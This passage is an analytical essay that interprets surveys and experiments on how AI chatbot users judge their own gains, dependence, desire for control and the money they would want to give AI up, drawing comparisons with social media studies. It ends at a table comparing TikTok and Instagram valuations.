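### Better thinking and too much dependence

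In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson asked 1,163 users of language models how AI had affected eight of their traits. For critical thinking, 42% said AI had improved it and 8% said it had made it worse. More users reported improvement than worsening for every trait, from motivation to learn new skills (52% against 5%) and written communication (49% against 6%) down to social skills (18% against 9%). Yet in the same survey, 39% said they were becoming overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. In addition, 39% felt at times that they were cheating, 51% felt lazy or caught themselves taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 22% had felt manipulated.

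These could mostly be different people. The 42% who say they think better and the 51% who say they feel lazy add up to 93%, so the two groups need not overlap at all. The shares for motivation and laziness add up to 103%, so at least about 3% of users must have given both answers. The real overlap is probably much larger, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

The questions also set different thresholds. To say that something has "improved", people have to judge the whole period, while anyone who took one shortcut last week can truthfully admit to being lazy at times. The same person can therefore give both answers without contradiction.

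"Critical thinking" is ambiguous too. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the three best objections to a business plan before showing it to a bank. Their plans are now better than they used to be, so they may reasonably say that AI has improved their thinking. But they might no longer be able to find the objections without help, in which case both "improved" and "overly dependent" would be accurate answers.

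The effect of AI may also depend on how people use it. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a study in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks like those in their jobs, some by hand and some with AI. Those who copied the AI's text felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result and found the work about 10% less meaningful. When they went back to writing by hand, their satisfaction with the outcome fell by 21%. Those who used AI to work on their own ideas scored about the same as people working without it. One person could use AI both ways in the same week, to copy a dull email and to develop a proposal, and so have both good and bad things to report. These scores again measure feelings, not skill.

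The share of users who have been manipulated could be higher than the 22% who have felt manipulated, because manipulation works best on people who don't notice it. It could also be lower, if some users meant only that a chatbot had flattered them and they had seen through it.

### What 80,508 Claude users told an AI interviewer

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is a far larger collection of users' own reports. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview conducted by the chatbot. People in 159 countries took part. Claude asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then asked, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" Eighty-one percent said yes.

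This test is easy to pass, because one good experience in three years counts as a step. The question also leaves out any steps in the other direction. Most of the steps were of the kind that the users Pew surveyed report. The largest group, 32%, described faster work, while 17% described a partner to think with, 10% described learning something, and 6% described emotional support.

Many interviewees first asked for more productivity but, when asked what that would give them, talked about time with their families. Some got that time. An office worker in Colombia, for example, spent a Tuesday cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks. But a freelance software engineer in France found that the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed and that they just had to work faster.

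Anthropic also had Claude search the interviews for five pairs of benefits and harms. For each, Claude recorded whether people had mentioned it and whether they had seen it firsthand or only expected it.

| Benefit or harm | Brought it up | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% |
| Losing mental skills | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% |
| Decisions harmed by unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
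| Emotional support | 16% | 13% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% |
| Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% |
| Economic gains | 28% | 19% |
| Losing work to AI | 18% | 4% |

Of those who talked about learning, 91% had already gained something, while 46% of those who worried about losing skills had seen it happen. We can't conclude from the table that the benefits are real and the harms mostly imagined. People notice a wrong answer, or an hour wasted checking one, within days, and most of those who brought up these harms had encountered them. Lost skills, dependence and displacement can take years to appear, and fewer than half of those who brought them up had seen them. We would expect this pattern whether the slow harms are rare or are common but haven't had time to show.

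The wording of the questions may have added to the difference. The question about benefits was about the past, while the question about concerns invited predictions by asking for ways AI "could be developed" that would go against the person's values.

Seeing a harm "at first hand" includes seeing it in somebody else. Teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to have witnessed a loss of skills, presumably in their students. Among people in the skilled trades, 45% had experienced gains in learning and only 4% had seen skills decline. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn, and that in schools students more often use it as a shortcut. That is plausible, but teachers may also notice a decline more easily than, say, an electrician learning alone at home, because they can compare this year's students with last year's.

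The same people often have both hopes and fears about AI. A lawyer in Israel was glad to save time on reviewing contracts but afraid of losing the ability to read them alone. The link was strongest for emotional support. People mentioned it as a benefit in 16% of interviews and dependence as a harm in 12%. Since 22% mentioned at least one, about 6% must have mentioned both, compared with the 2% or so expected if the two were unrelated. People who value the support are therefore unusually likely to worry about dependence, although most of them (about 10 in every 16) did not mention it.

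Part of this link could come from talkative people, who mention more of everything. Anthropic replies that an effect of the interview format should be about the same for every pair, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3 times what chance would give. The format therefore can't explain the whole link. A simpler explanation could still be that someone who uses AI for comfort has more reason to think about both sides of it than someone who uses it for spreadsheets.

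Anthropic acknowledges several limits of its study. The interviewees were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Claude interviewed them, asking about hopes before concerns, and also classified their answers. Some people may have been polite about AI because they were talking to one.

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude rated how much more productive each interviewee seemed to have become, and the average was 5.1 out of 7. On that scale, 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 mean increasingly large gains. The average is well into the gains, but readers who assume 4 is neutral will misjudge it. The interviewees weren't asked to rate this themselves, and 42% gave no clear indication of whether their productivity had changed.

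### Why users can misjudge their own gains

Like usage counts, nearly all these results leave out people who quit. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, 40 get nothing out of it and stop, and 61% of the other 60 say it makes them more productive. That is about 37% of everyone who tried it. We don't know how many people actually quit, but some do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed largely the same Americans twice, and the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in early spring to 21% in early summer. Some of that rise may come from people who misremembered or who simply had less need for AI that month.

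People who keep using AI can't see what would have happened without it. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% call it somewhat helpful, and 5% say it isn't helpful. But someone who asks about a sore knee, follows the advice and is well in two weeks will probably call the advice helpful, even if the knee would have healed anyway. Similarly, 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, and those who decide not to go never hear what the doctor would have told them.

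People can misjudge how AI affects even work they know well. In one trial, experienced software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Users who rate an answer as soon as they get it, such as by clicking a thumbs-up button, haven't yet had a chance to find out whether it was right.

Users also notice quick gains more easily than slow losses. A student who has a chatbot draft essays knows it saved two hours that night. If the student's own writing gets slightly worse each month, the change is too small to notice on any one evening, and by the end of the year the student may not remember how well they used to write.

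In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 56% worried that AI will leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of those who worried expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Anthropic concludes that people so far mostly anticipate dependence rather than experience it. But a fifth of 56% is about 11% of respondents, and a third of 44% is about 15%, so more than half of the people who expect significant disruption are not worried. They may be right not to worry, since a person can depend on glasses without being harmed by them. But if some of them do depend on AI in a harmful way, asking people whether they are worried will not identify them.

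These errors can also make AI look worse than it is. Guilt could lead the 39% who feel they are cheating to overstate the harm, and a small, steady benefit is as hard to notice as a small, steady loss. Question wording can shift answers in either direction. In surveys by Pew Research Center and by Rainie and Anderson, similar shares of users reported a gain in creativity (43% and 45%), but 22% reported harm in the first survey and only 8% in the second.

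Self-reports, like usage, are better evidence of some effects than of others. A bookkeeper who says that invoices now take half as long is probably right that they take less time, but the bookkeeper's opinion of how AI has affected their own judgement is much weaker evidence.

### Good for me, bad for society

Users say fairly positive things about what AI does for them, but adults are less hopeful about its effect on society. In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one.

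Comparing this with the 61% of users who feel more productive exaggerates the contrast, because users were asked about chatbots today, while all adults were asked about AI over two decades. A fairer comparison is with how the same adults expected AI to affect them personally over the same period, which was negatively for 31% and positively for 23%. That is a balance of −8 points, compared with −24 for society, so people are pessimistic about both but less so about themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that as use rose, a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives.

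Some of the remaining contrast is between users and non-users. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be negative and 9% expected it to be positive. Heavy users, who had used it "many times" or almost every day that month, split evenly at 29% each, so even the people who use AI most do not, as a group, expect it to be good for the country. Using AI may have made them more positive than non-users, or optimists may have been more inclined to use it.

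News coverage may be part of the explanation, because people know their own use of AI from experience but learn about other people's largely from the news. The news is more likely to report a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot than routine help with an invoice. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. If these views came only from the news, adults under 30 should be clearly more positive, since they are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support. But 49% of them say "hurt" and 23% say "help", compared with 32% and 11% of people over 65, many more of whom are unsure. Among those who chose one or the other, about 68% of the younger group and 74%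 of the older group say "hurt". People more familiar with chatbots seem more likely to have an opinion, but their opinions are only slightly more positive. That counts a little against the news explanation, though younger people read about the same cases.

People may also judge themselves too favorably, or others too harshly. Psychologists have long found that people expect the media to sway others more than themselves. In Elon's survey, users were five times as likely to say that AI had improved their critical thinking as that it had worsened it. Yet 55% of adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and only 15% were confident. A year earlier, Elon University's *Poll* found that adults expected more harm than good to all 12 human capacities it covered. If most users judge themselves correctly, these fears about others are too pessimistic, at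 least for now. But users could be wrong about themselves. People may notice in their colleagues or children a decline that they can't see in themselves, as the teachers in Anthropic's interviews seem to have done with their students.

People who say AI helps them and people who expect it to do harm could both be right, because AI may help its users while harming other people, or the same users in another role. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. But respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs, where AI can harm people who never use a chatbot. Heavy users and non-users were about equally likely to expect harm to privacy (69% and 68%) and jobs (57% and 58%). For education, where users can draw more on their own experience, 31% of heavy users expected harm, compared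 with 49% of non-users.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in its interviews with Claude users. The more AI had sped up people's work, the more likely they were to see a threat to their jobs, except that those whom AI had slowed down were also anxious. Someone whose work now takes half the time can reasonably report a benefit and just as reasonably wonder whether their employer will need fewer people next year.

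## What it means that most people want more control over AI

Many Americans who would accept help from AI also want more control over it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how much they would let AI assist them with day-to-day tasks. Thirteen percent answered "a lot", 60% "a little" and 27% "not at all", so 73% would accept at least some help. In the same survey, 61% wanted more control over AI in their lives, and 57% felt they had little or none.

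Pew first asked how much control people think they have "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". The answers were a great deal (4%), quite a bit (9%), some (30%), not too much (40%) and none (17%). It then asked how they feel about their control over "how" AI is used. People could say "I'm comfortable with the amount of control I have", "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life" or "Not sure". Someone who wants nothing to do with AI and someone who wants a chatbot to stop flattering them would probably both choose "more control".

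Pew Research Center (2025) asked the public and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024. The closest newer question, from Pew Research Center (2026), is only about healthcare and how much of a "say" people have over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI.

| Who answered | Date | Little or no control | Want more | Comfortable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | August 2024 | 59% | 55% | 19% | 26% |
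| AI experts | August–October 2024 | 46% | 57% | 38% | 4% |
| US adults | June 2025 | 57% | 61% | 17% | 21% |
| US adults, on healthcare | June 2026 | 53% | 63% | 21% | 16% |

The share of adults who want more control over AI rose 6 points between 2024 and 2025, which is too much to be due to chance. But people felt no less in control than a year earlier, and the share who were unsure fell by 5 points, so much of the rise may come from people making up their minds.

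### Deciding when one meets AI

Part of the control people want may be deciding whether they deal with AI at all. Patients, for example, seldom choose the software a clinic runs. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI in their care, yet 46% don't know whether any provider has ever used it. If AI helps make a diagnosis, 81% want to know, and 56% want to know even if it only schedules an appointment.

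Many people who want more control over AI would still accept its use. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 78% of adults would accept AI translating for a patient, but most of them (52% of all adults) wanted a human to do a final review. Resistance was greatest to AI deciding insurance claims, where 46% wanted it to play no part. A patient who wants a doctor to check the AI's work is asking for the doctor, rather than the patient, to have control.

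People can also mind learning that they dealt with AI, even when it helped them. Pew Research Center asked 2,505 people to imagine a helpful online chat with a customer service representative who turns out to be a chatbot. Although the help would be the same, 41% said learning this would make them feel worse about the experience, and 6% said it would make them feel better. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) connect the desire for control with a wish to recognise AI's work in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. They found that 76% think it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI made a picture, video or text, but 53% have little or no confidence that they can.

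### Setting what a tool does and keeps

People who are happy to use a chatbot may still want to choose what it remembers and who can read it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. That expectation is a reason to want privacy settings, but it doesn't show which ones people would value.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, tested nine such settings, which they found by examining 87 chatbot apps. They recruited 354 Americans who turned to a chatbot for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant considered four of the settings separately, imagining a new chatbot with that setting. For each, they rated how the setting would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they felt and how much they expected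 it to help.

The table gives the odds of a higher rating for six of the settings, compared with the option to delete a conversation. A figure of 0.25 means the odds were a quarter as high. Any figure of 0.74 or above could differ from 1 by chance.

| Setting | Willing to use | Feel protected | Expect it to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Use without an account | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
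| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Require an extra login check | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Keep conversations out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Run the AI on one's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

These figures compare each setting with a delete button, so a low figure means that the setting did less for people than the button did, not that they would rather have no setting at all.

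Part of the reason is that people understood deletion better. Running the AI on one's own device can keep a conversation away from the company entirely, but one participant thought this was meant to make the chatbot faster. A setting can also make people feel less safe by making them aware of a real risk. Many people hadn't considered that a company might train its model on their conversations until they saw the training opt-out, and some doubted that opting out would prevent it.

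Participants also disagreed about what protects them. Kwesi and colleagues counted 121 who saw an account as a way to keep other people out, and 110 who felt safest when nothing linked a conversation to their name. Requiring a login would take control away from the second group.

### Limiting one's own use, or limiting companies

Someone who asks for more control may also want help with their own habits. Pew's control questions don't mention habits, and a person who opens ChatGPT too often probably wouldn't describe the problem as "how AI is used in your life". In the 2025 survey's closest question, Pew Research Center found that 51% were extremely or very concerned that people will get worse at doing things on their own because of AI, but this concern is about other people as much as oneself. Some users told Elon University's pollsters that they themselves were becoming too dependent, but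 they didn't say that they wanted a limit. Experiments in which people can pay for limits on their own use are a better test of whether they want them.

There is more evidence that people want public control over companies. In 2024, 58% of adults told Pew Research Center they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In February 2026, Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. So many people seem to want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt it will do so well.

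The words "in your life" are consistent with this meaning. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, an applicant can't change the bank's settings, so a law is probably the only control they can get. The same is true of job applicants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay by a pollster, describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers.

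### Wanting control does not show harm

People want control over useful things as well as harmful ones. Office workers, for example, argue over the thermostat but still want heating. So the fact that most people want more control over AI does not show that it is harming them.

AI experts show most clearly that people can want more control over AI and still expect to benefit from it. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public, yet about the same share of each group wanted more control. At least 33% of the experts must have both expected to benefit and wanted more control, which is more than half of those who wanted it. Experts were twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with the control they had, while a much larger share of the public was unsure.

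Among the public, too, most people who wanted more control over AI in 2025 would not have refused its help, since 61% wanted more control and only 27% would refuse help. Kennedy and colleagues also found that people with postgraduate degrees were more willing to accept help from AI than people with no education beyond high school (85% against 64%) and more likely to want control over it (69% against 51%). If the desire for control came mainly from people who reject AI, we would expect it to be less common in the more accepting group.

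Businesses want control over AI partly because they think they have something commercially valuable to protect. In research described by the Foundation for American Innovation, 86% of business owners and senior executives agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. More than half worried that competitors would benefit from AI trained on their company's data.

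The 61% figure shows that many people think their present arrangement with AI could be better. This could be true whether AI does them good or harm overall. In 2024, 43% of the public expected AI to harm them more than benefit them, and some of those people presumably want more control for that reason.

### Using AI does not show consent

Using AI does not mean that a person agreed to it. Use is good evidence of benefit only if people choose freely, and 57% feel they have little or no control over whether AI is part of their lives. Some of them encounter it by default or because an employer requires it.

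The feeling of having no choice about AI is a much stronger objection to counting everyone who "interacts with AI" as a willing user than to counting people who open ChatGPT. A person can feel powerless over their bank's software and still feel free to close a chatbot. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so declining is clearly possible. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, yet they are less likely than older people to feel they lack control. Kennedy and colleagues found that 42% of them felt they had little or no control, compared with 74% of people aged 65 and over.

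People also can't consent to something they don't know about, and 46% are unsure whether a provider has used AI in their care. Of the 607 people surveyed by Pew Research Center who knew that a provider had, 32% said they understood how it was used not too well or not at all, and only 22% said they understood it very or extremely well.

People can distrust AI and still consent to using it, just as they can buy a used car from a dealer they don't quite trust. The Next Web (2026) quotes Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew as saying that Americans may use AI but are "still highly skeptical" of it.

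### Control is easy to want when it costs nothing

Pew's question did not mention any drawbacks to having more control. People might answer differently if more control meant spending an evening adjusting settings or using a less useful tool. The question also had no option for people who would like more control but not enough to do anything about it, so some of the 61% may have only a weak preference.

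People notice the drawbacks of a particular setting once they think about it. Participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues thought an extra login check protected them about as well as deletion, but it did less than deletion to make them willing to use the chatbot. One said that people with anxiety need help immediately. Memory involved a harder trade-off, because a chatbot that stores no past conversations can't reveal a person's secrets later, but it also can't track patterns in how they feel. One participant compared using such a chatbot to starting over with a new therapist every time.

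The study also provides some evidence on whether people use the controls they already have. Among those who rated each setting, 46% had deleted an emotional conversation, 35% had used a chatbot without logging in, and 25% had deleted an account and its data. Only 14% had opted out of training, and 4% had run the AI on their own device. These are self-reports from roughly 150 people per setting, all of whom already confided in chatbots, so the shares among all users could be quite different.

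People might leave every setting alone even if they want control very much, so low use doesn't prove that they are content. Many apps don't offer on-device processing, and people are unlikely to look for a switch they don't understand. Others don't believe the switches work. Kwesi and colleagues found that 34% of participants doubted the controls would do what they promised, and 17% thought no control could really protect them.

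Getting more control may not make people better off either. About a third of participants said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them speak more openly. Speaking openly could make a chatbot more helpful, but if the company keeps a copy of what users delete, the delete button will have led them to reveal more than they otherwise would. Earlier privacy research found a similar "control paradox", in which people with more control over their data took greater risks with it.

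### A survey that could tell the wishes apart

A pollster could ask 4,000 adults whether they ever use a chatbot, along with Pew's two control questions so that the results are comparable. In June 2026, 51% did, so this would give about 2,000 users and 2,000 non-users. The pollster would then ask separately about AI that people open themselves and AI that others use on them. This would distinguish a non-user who wants control over a hospital's software from a daily user who wants a chatbot to forget a conversation.

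Next, the pollster would ask about each of the four wishes, mentioning a tradeoff to only a randomly chosen half of each group. At the end, everyone would get a chance to act.

| Wish | Cost to name | Real choice to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when one meets AI | Some searches take longer | Hide AI summaries in search results |
| Set what a tool keeps | The user has to explain things again | Turn off a chatbot's memory |
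| Limit one's own use | Nobody can lift the limit until the next day | Set a daily time limit |
| Have public control over companies | New features arrive six months later | Give part of the survey payment to a group that campaigns for AI rules, give it to one that campaigns against them, or keep it |

Suppose a survey asks half its users whether they want a chatbot to forget their conversations, and asks the other half the same question but mentions a drawback. If 60% of the first half said yes and only 25% of the second, more than half of the original support would have depended on leaving out the drawback. With about 1,000 users in each half, chance could shift the difference by only 4 or 5 points. If support stayed near 60% in the second half, the objection that people agree too easily would be much weaker, at least for that setting.

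The real choices would test whether people act on their answers. Non-users have no chatbot memory to turn off, but they can hide search summaries or give money away. The pollster could let some people change a setting with one tap and give others written instructions. If 40% changed it with one tap and 10% with instructions, effort would be stopping many people who want the control. If hardly anyone changed it either way, people might not want the control much or might not trust it, so the pollster should also ask whether they believe the setting works. A month later, the pollster could check how many people had changed it back.

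Even then, the survey would measure what people want, not whether getting it does them good. Finding that out would take a randomised trial of the setting.

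## What people would have to be paid to give AI up

People can easily tell a pollster that they value AI, even if they value it very little. Economists instead ask how much money a person would want in return for going without it. The smallest payment the person would take is called their willingness to accept. A usage log counts someone who would give up chatbots for a dollar and someone who would refuse $500 as one user each, but this measure distinguishes them. It also reflects the alternatives people have, because someone who could manage nearly as well with a search engine has little reason to ask for much.

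In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users of AI in July 2025 and again in March 2026 what they would have to be paid to give it up. In 2026 the average amount was $124.50 for a month without AI, but half of users would have accepted about $11.

### One random offer each

Most people would struggle to name a price for going without AI, so the researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a specific sum. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The 2026 survey covered 1,908 people from an online research platform, or roughly 270 for each amount. All of them had used AI at least once or twice.

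A person who accepts $50 shows only that their price is $50 or less. Across many people, though, the share who accept rises with the offer, and the researchers fitted a curve to that rise:

share accepting p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α sets how many people accept the smallest offers, and β sets how quickly acceptance grows as the offer does. The median is the price at which exactly half accept:

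median = e^(−α/β)

The mean comes from the people who refuse. It is the area under the demand curve, which plots the share who would keep AI at each price:

mean = area under (1 − share accepting p dollars), from p = 0 to p = 500

This area is the average of the users' prices. Suppose three users have prices of $10, $50 and $300. All three refuse offers below $10, two refuse offers between $10 and $50, and one refuses offers between $50 and $300. The area is $10 × 1 + $40 × 2/3 + $250 × 1/3 = $120, which is also the average of the three prices.

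The published median and mean for 2026 correspond to an α of about −1 and a β of about 0.41, which gives roughly this curve:

| Offer for one month | Share who would keep AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The curve is a little too high at the top offer of $500, which only 12% actually refused, but correcting that point would lower the mean by only about $8.

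### Who holds the value

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18–64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Total per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The paper's text gives a different 2025 median, $2.27, so the exact figure is uncertain. By either figure, the median more than tripled by 2026. A smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024 found a median of only $0.52. Late adopters have not yet pulled the average down, although the number of users grew by about 17%.

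Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the mean monthly payment of $124.50 by 115.33 million users and by twelve months, for a total of about $172 billion. They treat this as consumer surplus, the value users place on a product beyond what they pay for it. Three-quarters of the respondents had no paid subscription, so for most respondents the whole payment is surplus. The researchers compare the total with the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on such tools in 2025, and conclude that users get most of the gain and the companies relatively little.

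The same calculation with the median gives about $16 billion. This is what the total would be if every user valued AI only as much as the one in the middle. It isn't a rival estimate of the surplus, because a total has to include people who would hold out for much more. The three imaginary users would together lose $360 worth of value, $300 of it from one person, but three times their median price of $50 is only $150.

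The gap between the two sums means that a minority of users holds nearly all of the measured value. On the curve above, the 29% of users who would refuse $100 account for more than 90% of the $172 billion, and the half with the lowest prices account for less than 1%. The average of $1,500 a year per American user is therefore correct, but most users would put the value of AI to them far lower.

How often people use AI best predicts how much they would have to be paid to give it up. With other differences held constant, the median payment was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and $9.10 a month higher for people who use AI for work than for people who don't. Income made little difference. We would expect this pattern if people use AI more because they get more out of it, but also if regular use made them dependent.

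The total also depends heavily on the $500 cap. People who refuse $500 might want $600 or $60,000, but the researchers didn't ask. They count them all at $500 and describe this as conservative. On the same curve, a cap of $200 would give a mean of about $65 and a total near $90 billion, while a cap of $1,000 would give a mean of about $200 and a total near $280 billion. With no cap, the total would be infinite because the curve falls so slowly. The median would be the same under any of these caps.

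### What an unpaid answer can show

None of the respondents received the money or lost access to AI, so those who refused $500 gave up no actual money. Some may have refused because they disliked the idea or didn't believe the offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could distort the figures, but argue that the distortion should be much the same in both years, which would make the increase between them more reliable than the figure for either year.

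Studies of Facebook give some idea of how much real money changes the answers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the same method on 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries and told them that some offers would be real. The median American wanted $49 to leave Facebook for a month. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked a similar question with no money at stake, and *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026) reports a median of $99 among users. But another experiment with real money, by Hunt Allcott and other economists, produced a median of $100, so the gap between $49 and $99 isn't clear evidence that unpaid answers are too high. How researchers find their participants may affect the answers as much as whether they pay them.

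People can also ask for too little. In the 13-country study, the researchers emailed 381 of the people who had said yes and offered them the money. Only 170 accepted, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month. Some probably never saw the email, and others may have found Facebook harder to leave than they expected.

The AI survey has another weakness, which better incentives wouldn't remove. People who join online research panels may be keener on technology than other AI users. The researchers took the number of users from a separate national survey, but this doesn't correct their estimate of the payment each user would want, and regular users, who ask for the most, made up 44% of the sample.

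Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that their estimate is not a full account of welfare, because it leaves out companies' profits and effects such as addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Counting some of these would make the estimated benefit larger. Lost expertise is a more serious problem because it can raise the measured surplus. People who can no longer write a letter alone will want more money to give up chatbots for a month, but that amount is a poor measure of how much better off they are than if they had never started using them.

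The same is true of pressure from an employer. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs. If a manager expects them to use it, a month without it could hurt their performance reviews, and their price would include that risk even if the tool didn't improve their work.

Finally, multiplying by twelve assumes that people would have to be paid twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. The researchers think it might take more than that, but it could also take less, since people who have to do without something often find other ways to manage.

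### Paying to stay and wanting money to leave

Social media is the best precedent for these figures, because researchers have compared how much people would have to be paid to quit with how quitting affects them.

Sunstein asked some people what they would pay to use Facebook and others what they would want for giving it up. Among Facebook users, the median answers were $5 and $99 a month. People commonly ask about twice as much for giving something up as they would pay to get it, so a ratio of twenty to one is far larger than usual. Some people who said they would pay almost nothing were probably protesting a fee for something that had always been free. Others may have thought of better uses for the money, or decided that their time on Facebook was wasted. The AI study asked only about giving up access, on the grounds that users already have it, so it can't show whether the same gap exists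 for AI.

Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to leave the site for four weeks. They then paid a randomly chosen group of those who wanted less than $102 to leave. They report that leaving raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, as it did when they paid people to cut back on several apps. The people who left Facebook were slightly happier and less anxious, but the median payment they wanted for another month away was still about $86.

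If the price measured only how good people feel, it should have fallen to zero. Sunstein suggests several reasons why it didn't. People may have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it only a little. The improvement may have been too small for them to notice, or they may have noticed it and still not wanted to be the only one in their group of friends who had left.

Those who defend valuations argue instead that people want things from Facebook that questions about mood don't capture, and Sunstein takes this explanation seriously too. In the experiment, people who stayed on Facebook knew more about politics than those who left, and political news may well make people more anxious. Someone could reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in return for knowing what is going on and hearing from relatives. A hedonist would have to call that choice a mistake, but a desire theorist would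 not, and an objective list theorist might think the person had chosen well.

This is a good reply, but it means that a high price is no longer evidence that AI makes people feel better, which we would need to measure separately. The price can still be evidence that people want AI for some reason they consider worth paying for.

The experiment also excluded the 39% of Facebook users who wanted $102 or more to deactivate their accounts, and they may have had the most to lose. The same design would be even less informative for AI, because more than 90% of the measured value belongs to people who would refuse $100. One experiment blocked people's AI assistants for two weeks, but we would learn little about the total value from even a long block if the people who value AI most declined to take part.

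### Overuse and what it costs

The price people ask for giving something up entirely may also fail to show that they would like to use it less. Allcott and colleagues tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some of them could set daily limits that took effect the next day and blocked an app once they had used up their time on it. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which a person with full self-control would have no reason to do.

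The people paid to cut back received $2.50 for each hour they gave up over three weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on social media than the comparison group, which suggests that use is partly habit. The economists combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

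Even so, the estimated cost of all this overuse is modest, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single social media platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, a defender of valuations can subtract the whole cost of overuse and still have a large benefit left.

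However, the result of the subtraction is only as reliable as the surplus estimate it starts from. Some of those estimates are based on the payments that Facebook users demanded, and the dispute is about whether such payments measure benefit.

The wording of the AI question partly guards against self-control problems, because the month without AI would start tomorrow and people decide before the temptation arrives. At that point, the late-night user described earlier would have planned to skip the hour. People who knew they overused AI and regretted it could accept a small payment, or even welcome the excuse to stop. A high price is therefore better evidence of benefit than a long session, but it doesn't rule out harms that users don't know about.

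### Products people use and wish away

Each of these prices is for quitting while everyone else carries on as before. Someone who quits Instagram while the people around them keep using it may miss their news and invitations. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to consider a case in which the other participants at their university would quit too.

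| Average value of four weeks to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Wanted for leaving when some others might leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

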